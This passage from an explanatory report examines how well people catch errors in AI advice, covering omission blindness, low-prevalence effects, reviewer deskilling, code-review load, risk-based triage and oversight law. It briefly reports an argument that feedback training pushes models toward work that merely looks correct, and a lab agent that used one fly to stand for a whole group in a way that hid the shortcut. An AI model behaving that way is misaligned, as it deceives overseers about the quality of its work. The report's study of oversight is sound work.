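|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 50 | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| Missing document | 50 | 15 | 7 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 11 | 29 |

The lawyer alone would catch 50 of the 100 wrong memos. When the judge checks first, the lawyer catches 11 of the 40 that the judge misses, or 28%. Adding a third check that found every false statement would stop only one more wrong memo, while a separate document search that found half of the missing documents would stop 14.

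AI reviewers seem to share this weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a person who read all the systems' comments might have had to dismiss many of them.

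People miss omissions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. If an AI judge had screened the messages first, omissions would probably have made up most of the errors left for the doctors to find. The paper also tested five kinds of remedy for AI judges, including more votes and different prompts, but none made the judges detect omissions well enough to be usable for that task.

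Training can make the overlap worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes a model towards work that looks correct to people, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones they miss. That argument is about AI safety research, but a law firm could have the same problem if it used its lawyers' corrections to improve the agent. The agent would learn to stop inventing notice periods, because lawyers strike those out, but it might go on missing amendments.

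One partial remedy is to have people review some cases that the AI didn't flag. In the food assistance simulation, if the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their error target when staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did when staff also did ordinary reviews. If the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it couldn't detect some types of error.

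### Why a better agent can have a worse reviewer

Reviewers' catch rates also change with the agent's error rate. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this low-prevalence effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

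Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, but they don't become much worse at telling targets from other things. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention.

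A reviewer could therefore catch a smaller share of a better agent's errors, but fewer errors would usually still get through. With Wolfe and colleagues' figures, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 trials when targets are common and 3 when they are rare. If an agent's error rate halves, a lawyer who used to miss half of the wrong memos would have to miss all of them to let as many through as before.

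It is also uncertain how strongly the effect applies to memos. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each trial whether they had been right. Lawyers seldom get such feedback, but one who has approved 50 memos without a complaint may reasonably conclude that errors are rare.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only adding short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms.

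A reviewer may also check less on purpose, and for good reason. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who keeps checking a draft until another minute is no longer worth it. Let *κ* be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the time to repair it, and *C* the time it costs later if nobody finds it. If *x* is the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error, another minute of checking finds it with a probability of about *x*/*κ* and saves *C* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when

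*x* = *κ* / (*C* − *R*)

With Lijo's figures of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it slips through, the reviewer stops when *x* falls to 0.85%. The agent's error rate isn't in the formula, so it affects how long the reviewer checks but not how many errors remain:

| Agent's error rate | Time spent checking | Catch rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
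| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Cutting the agent's error rate from 10% to 2% saves eight minutes per memo but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. Halving the time it takes to find an error would halve the residual error rate to 0.42%. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and the residual rate varies somewhat under other assumptions.

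In the model, trusting an agent too much can waste more time than trusting it too little. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per memo, but the extra errors later waste about 46. A reviewer who instead overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes per memo.

### Can reviewers lose their skill?

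A reviewer who stops doing the work may also get worse at it. The best-known evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). After doctors began using AI, they found fewer adenomas without it than they had before. The four centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare 795 examinations from before it arrived with 648 later ones done without it.

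The 6-point drop in detection has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they had learned to work long before AI arrived.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection, and doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which might partly be a return to normal after an unusually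 good period.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. But the data are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

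The two studies may not contradict each other. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested them after the AI was gone. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, so the effect could wear off. But it would have little chance to wear off at a law firm that uses its agent every day. If the firm's lawyers caught 40% of the remaining errors instead of 50%, the residual error rate in the first example would rise from 2% to 2.4%.

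### When checking takes longer than doing the work

An agent saves time only if asking it, checking its answer and repairing the errors takes less time than doing the work without it. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer three hours to write alone. With the agent, the request takes 10 minutes and checking takes an hour. The lawyer finds an error in 7% of memos and spends two hours on each repair. That averages 78 minutes per memo, a saving of 1 hour 42 minutes. If a proper check means rereading every contract, which takes two and a half hours, the saving shrinks to 12 minutes.

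Missed errors also do harm. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved per task by the additional errors per task, which gives the loss per error, measured in working time, above which the agent is no longer worthwhile. If using the agent with a one-hour check saves 102 minutes per memo but lets through two more errors per 100 memos than a lawyer working alone, the threshold is 5,100 minutes, or 85 hours. The agent would be a good choice for memos where a typical mistake takes ten hours to fix, but not for the sale of a division, where the harm from a mistake could outweigh 85 hours of saved work.

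Checking also limits how much a faster or better model can help. Lijo compares two claims about GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. In the underlying paper, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast when an expert reviews each output and redoes the bad ones. Even if every output were perfect, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

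Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, calls this problem the "verification burden". Wilkins (2026) reports in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* that Feigh points to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems and argues that checking is a different kind of work from writing. Writers can usually tell when a draft is finished, but checkers have trouble knowing when to stop because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

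Wilkins concludes that AI is more trouble than it is worth, which goes further than Feigh's argument. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) cites a large study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. Answers in that job are fairly standard and easy to check.

The person who uses the agent doesn't always do the checking. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that people who pass on poorly checked work leave judges, clients and colleagues to find the mistakes. A firm that measures only how fast its lawyers finish will count the checking they skipped as time saved.

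### Twice the code and half the scrutiny

Programming offers the clearest record of output outgrowing the capacity to review it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review) rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but the researchers can confidently attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI.

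The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People did more reviewing in total, even though they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

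Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. The automated reviewers may have been good enough, or the AI-written code may have needed less correction. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works now may be hard to maintain later, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The measures are therefore stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

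Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of those without. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

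### Where to spend the reviewers' time

A firm that can't review everything should review a memo when

*e* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Here *e* is the chance that the memo is wrong, *L* the loss if the error gets through, *c* the chance that the reviewer would catch it and *k* the cost of the review. This is the same comparison a lawyer makes when deciding whether to read an explanation, except that *L* is now the firm's loss.

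| Memo and reviewer | Chance of error | Loss | Catch rate | Expected benefit | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal, firm's lawyer | 4% | $2,000 | 50% | $40 | $100 |
| Sale of a division, firm's lawyer | 4% | $500,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $400 |
| Foreign law, firm's lawyer | 20% | $20,000 | 10% | $400 | $600 |
| Foreign law, specialist | 20% | $20,000 | 60% | $2,400 | $1,500 |

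The foreign-law memo is the most likely to be wrong, but it isn't worth showing to a lawyer who would rarely notice the error, so the firm should pay for the specialist. If there aren't enough hours to review every memo that passes the test, the firm should start with those that offer the largest expected benefit per hour.

The inputs are estimates, but many decisions don't require precise ones. Reviewing the sale memo would still be worthwhile if the true loss were only $50,000. Reviewing the renewals would become worthwhile if their error rate rose above 10%, so the firm still needs to grade a random sample of them to detect such a rise. The cost of review should also include the cost of wrongly rejecting sound memos.

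The same rule applies to whether a memo needs a second reader. After the first lawyer has caught half the errors, the sale memo has about a 2% chance of being wrong. A second lawyer who catches a quarter of what the first one missed is worth an expected $2,500, well above the additional $400 cost. For the foreign-law memo, a second specialist with the same catch rate on the remaining errors would be worth an expected $400 but cost $1,500.

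### One radiologist or two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish mammography trial, which tested this kind of allocation on a large scale. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk images, and two read the high-risk images.

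The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection and workload figures from Sánchez:

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
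| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Reading workload | – | 44.2% lower |

The programme found roughly 75 more cancers with a 44.2% lower workload. If workload means the number of readings, that reduction implies about 1.12 readings per woman, so about 12% of the images went to a second radiologist.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, so they are the trial's closest measure of missed errors. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than two readers, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

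The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the images from that of the AI's help in reading them. Sorting might also have helped by giving radiologists a pile in which cancer was less rare, but the trial didn't test this.

A law firm could sort its memos by risk in the same way, but a single reader would protect it less, because a lawyer who reads only the memo never sees the contract, whereas every radiologist in the trial looked at the image. The firm also has no equivalent of an interval cancer, since a missed amendment may not be discovered for years. To find out what its single readers miss, it would have to give a second lawyer a random sample of the memos they approved, along with the full contract files.

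## What laws and guidelines require, and who answers for errors

Most of the main laws and guidelines on AI advice require procedures, such as training the reviewer or explaining the basis of a recommendation. None of them requires reviewers to catch a particular share of errors. An organisation can follow the procedures without finding out how many errors its reviewers miss.

### The EU AI Act and its delay

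The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations to a human decision-maker.

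Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Neither article requires evidence that the overseers catch errors. A bank could plausibly comply by training its loan officers, warning them about automation bias and letting them overrule the AI, even if the officers almost never noticed a bad recommendation. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure, and it applies to the AI system, not to the loan officer's final decisions.

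The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and lawmakers fast-tracked them to finish before the original date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

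Even then, these rules may not cover some advisory agents. An agent that only prepares material for a person to assess can fall outside the high-risk class unless it profiles people, but its developer must document why. Calling an agent advisory may therefore remove the legal duty to make it easy to oversee. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers update AI agents often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

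Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. From February 2025, organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman calls this an "obligation of means". Because some training makes people feel better informed without improving their judgement, a firm could comply with Article 4 and still have poor reviewers.

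### Singapore suggests measuring the reviewers

Singapore has a voluntary framework for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It first appeared in January 2026, and the current version dates from May, with an update in June.

IMDA recommends human approval at important points, including final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law. Reviewers should know the subject well and understand how agents commonly fail, for example by relying on outdated policies. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require reviewers to write down their reasons before they approve or reject the action. IMDA also recommends testing an agent repeatedly with small changes to its inputs, and examining its intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

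One of the framework's case studies describes a problem like the one with the steel contract. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a client's documents. During development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when the files contained several versions of a document, including expired ones. The developers fixed this by recording how documents were related and when each expired, so that the agent used only current ones. A law firm could link each contract to its amendments in the same way, which would be more reliable than telling the agent to look for them.

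The framework suggests ways to measure whether reviewers are doing their job, which the AI Act's rules on oversight do not. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take. A low rejection rate or very quick responses may mean that reviewers are approving everything without reading it.

IMDA sets no targets for these figures, which is probably wise, because a lawyer who had to reject 5% of memos could meet the target by rejecting sound ones. The firm would still need to plant errors or reread a random sample to find out whether the lawyer rejects the right memos.

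### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, whether software for clinicians counts as a medical device depends partly on whether they can check its advice. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software from the definition of a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The US Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, isn't legally binding.

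The exemption has four conditions. One excludes software that analyses medical images, and another requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information.

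Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from information such as blood pressure and smoking history. If the same software predicts a problem in the next 24 hours, the rules apply.

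The FDA also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a single 2004 conference paper. Shaw and Nave's experiment with a time limit found no such increase. The restriction still makes sense, because doctors need time to check the evidence.

A bigger weakness is that the exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the advice, not on whether they do so successfully. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had the full written cases, yet errors in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered their scores. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations clinicians should catch.

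### Courts and invented cases

Courts have addressed invented sources more directly. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require that filings include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In US federal courts, a general rule, Rule 11, already required lawyers who sign a filing to certify that they have made reasonable inquiries into its legal arguments.

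The Florida rule comes closest to requiring a result, because a single invented case makes the verification false. But it covers only the authorities in the filing, so checking them won't reveal an important case that the AI left out.

A lawyer has to open a case and read it to check that it exists, because a working link doesn't prove that the case is genuine. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge attached a copy of one of the invented cases to the decision. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis loaded the invented case's full text and added links to the citations inside it. They removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented cases. Both databases have also occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation number.

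### How the rules apply to the steel memo

None of these rules would have done much to protect the company that sold its steel-buying division. The table assumes that its law firm works in the place each rule covers:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the memo? | Does it demand a measured result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 at the earliest | Probably not, because advice on a private contract isn't on the high-risk list | No |
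| AI Act, Article 4 | Law, in force | Yes | No |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary | Yes, if the firm adopts it | No, but it suggests tracking rejection rates and response times |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding interpretation of a law | No | No, though developers should describe their study results |
| Florida's filing rule | Court rule, adopted in May 2026 | No, unless the memo's authorities go into a court filing | In effect, because every authority must exist |

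### Who pays for wrong advice

The seller would therefore have to rely on ordinary contract and negligence law, which varies by country. It would normally claim against the law firm that advised it. The claim would depend mainly on whether the lawyer took reasonable care, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. A firm that approved the memo without looking for amendments would have a weak defence.

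The law firm could then try to recover its loss from the agent's developer, but its chances would depend heavily on their contract, and software suppliers often limit their liability. IMDA advises organisations to check how contracts with outside suppliers divide responsibility, including any performance guarantees, and to reconsider using the agent if the gaps leave too much risk. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, wouldn't cover the seller's financial loss because they compensate people for harm such as injury and damaged property.

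A deployer can be liable for advice it gives the public through a chatbot, as the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. A customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though its answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

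The Canadian tribunal found that the customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. A lawyer can't use that argument so easily, because clients pay lawyers to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court fined the lawyers and their firm. So a company can be liable for what its AI tells customers, and a professional can be liable for AI advice that they adopt. Neither case settled what the developer of the underlying model might owe, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

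The division of responsibility is still disputed in medicine. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

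The provider groups have an interest in this outcome, but their argument is strong for faults in the model, which a hospital may be unable to detect. It is weaker when the hospital causes the error, for example by connecting the device to incomplete patient records.

### Blame without the means to prevent errors

A rule that requires a person to check an algorithm's output can also determine who gets blamed for errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are often unable to do the oversight assigned to them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and developers shift responsibility to the workers who use the algorithms.

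In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh make a similar argument about AI agents. They warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Passi and Singh argue that users must know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and be able to control it if they are to intervene in time. They think developers concentrate on pause buttons and approval requests because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. In one study they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages while working on a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user would have had to read 7,230 words to check their work.

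Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and its answer was close enough to pass because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. A reviewer who saw only the final figures would have approved them, and might have taken the blame when the same shortcut failed on other data.

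This fieldwork shows how hard oversight can be, but not how often workers take the blame unfairly. The lawyers in *Mata* are a poor example of a crumple zone, because they could have looked up the cases before filing. The self-represented people in about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database may be better examples, since many of them won't know how to verify a citation.

One reply to the objection is that an organisation can make people responsible for oversight if it also gives them the means to do it. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers provide time, training and staff for the work, and specify who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or contest its output. Teams and management should also have review procedures, so that oversight doesn't depend on one user. If a proper check takes two and a half hours per contract, the lawyer with sixty contracts to clear by Friday would need 150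 hours. The firm would have to assign about four lawyers for the week or accept responsibility for a lighter check.

Passi and Singh also want deployers to insist on audit rights before they adopt an agent. These would include access to relevant logs, independent assessments, and clear rules on how long the supplier keeps data and when it must disclose it. The logs would help the law firm find out why a memo was wrong and could support a claim against the developer.

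They recommend that developers explain what each control does, show the information that matters most for the task instead of every log entry, and let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it.

Time and authority may not be enough, however, because wrong advice can mislead even experienced specialists, as Dratsch and colleagues found. Green therefore proposed that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it as the agency plans. The public would be able to review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

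Green's approach is the clearest of these in requiring evidence that human oversight works. This requirement could delay useful systems, and people working without AI also make mistakes, so the evidence should compare the AI-assisted arrangement with the existing one, as the Swedish mammography trial did.

A law firm could run a smaller test before it introduces an agent. If its lawyers caught most invented notice periods but few missing amendments, the firm could fairly hold them responsible only for catching invented notice periods, and it would need another check for missing amendments. The firm would still answer to its client for both kinds of error.
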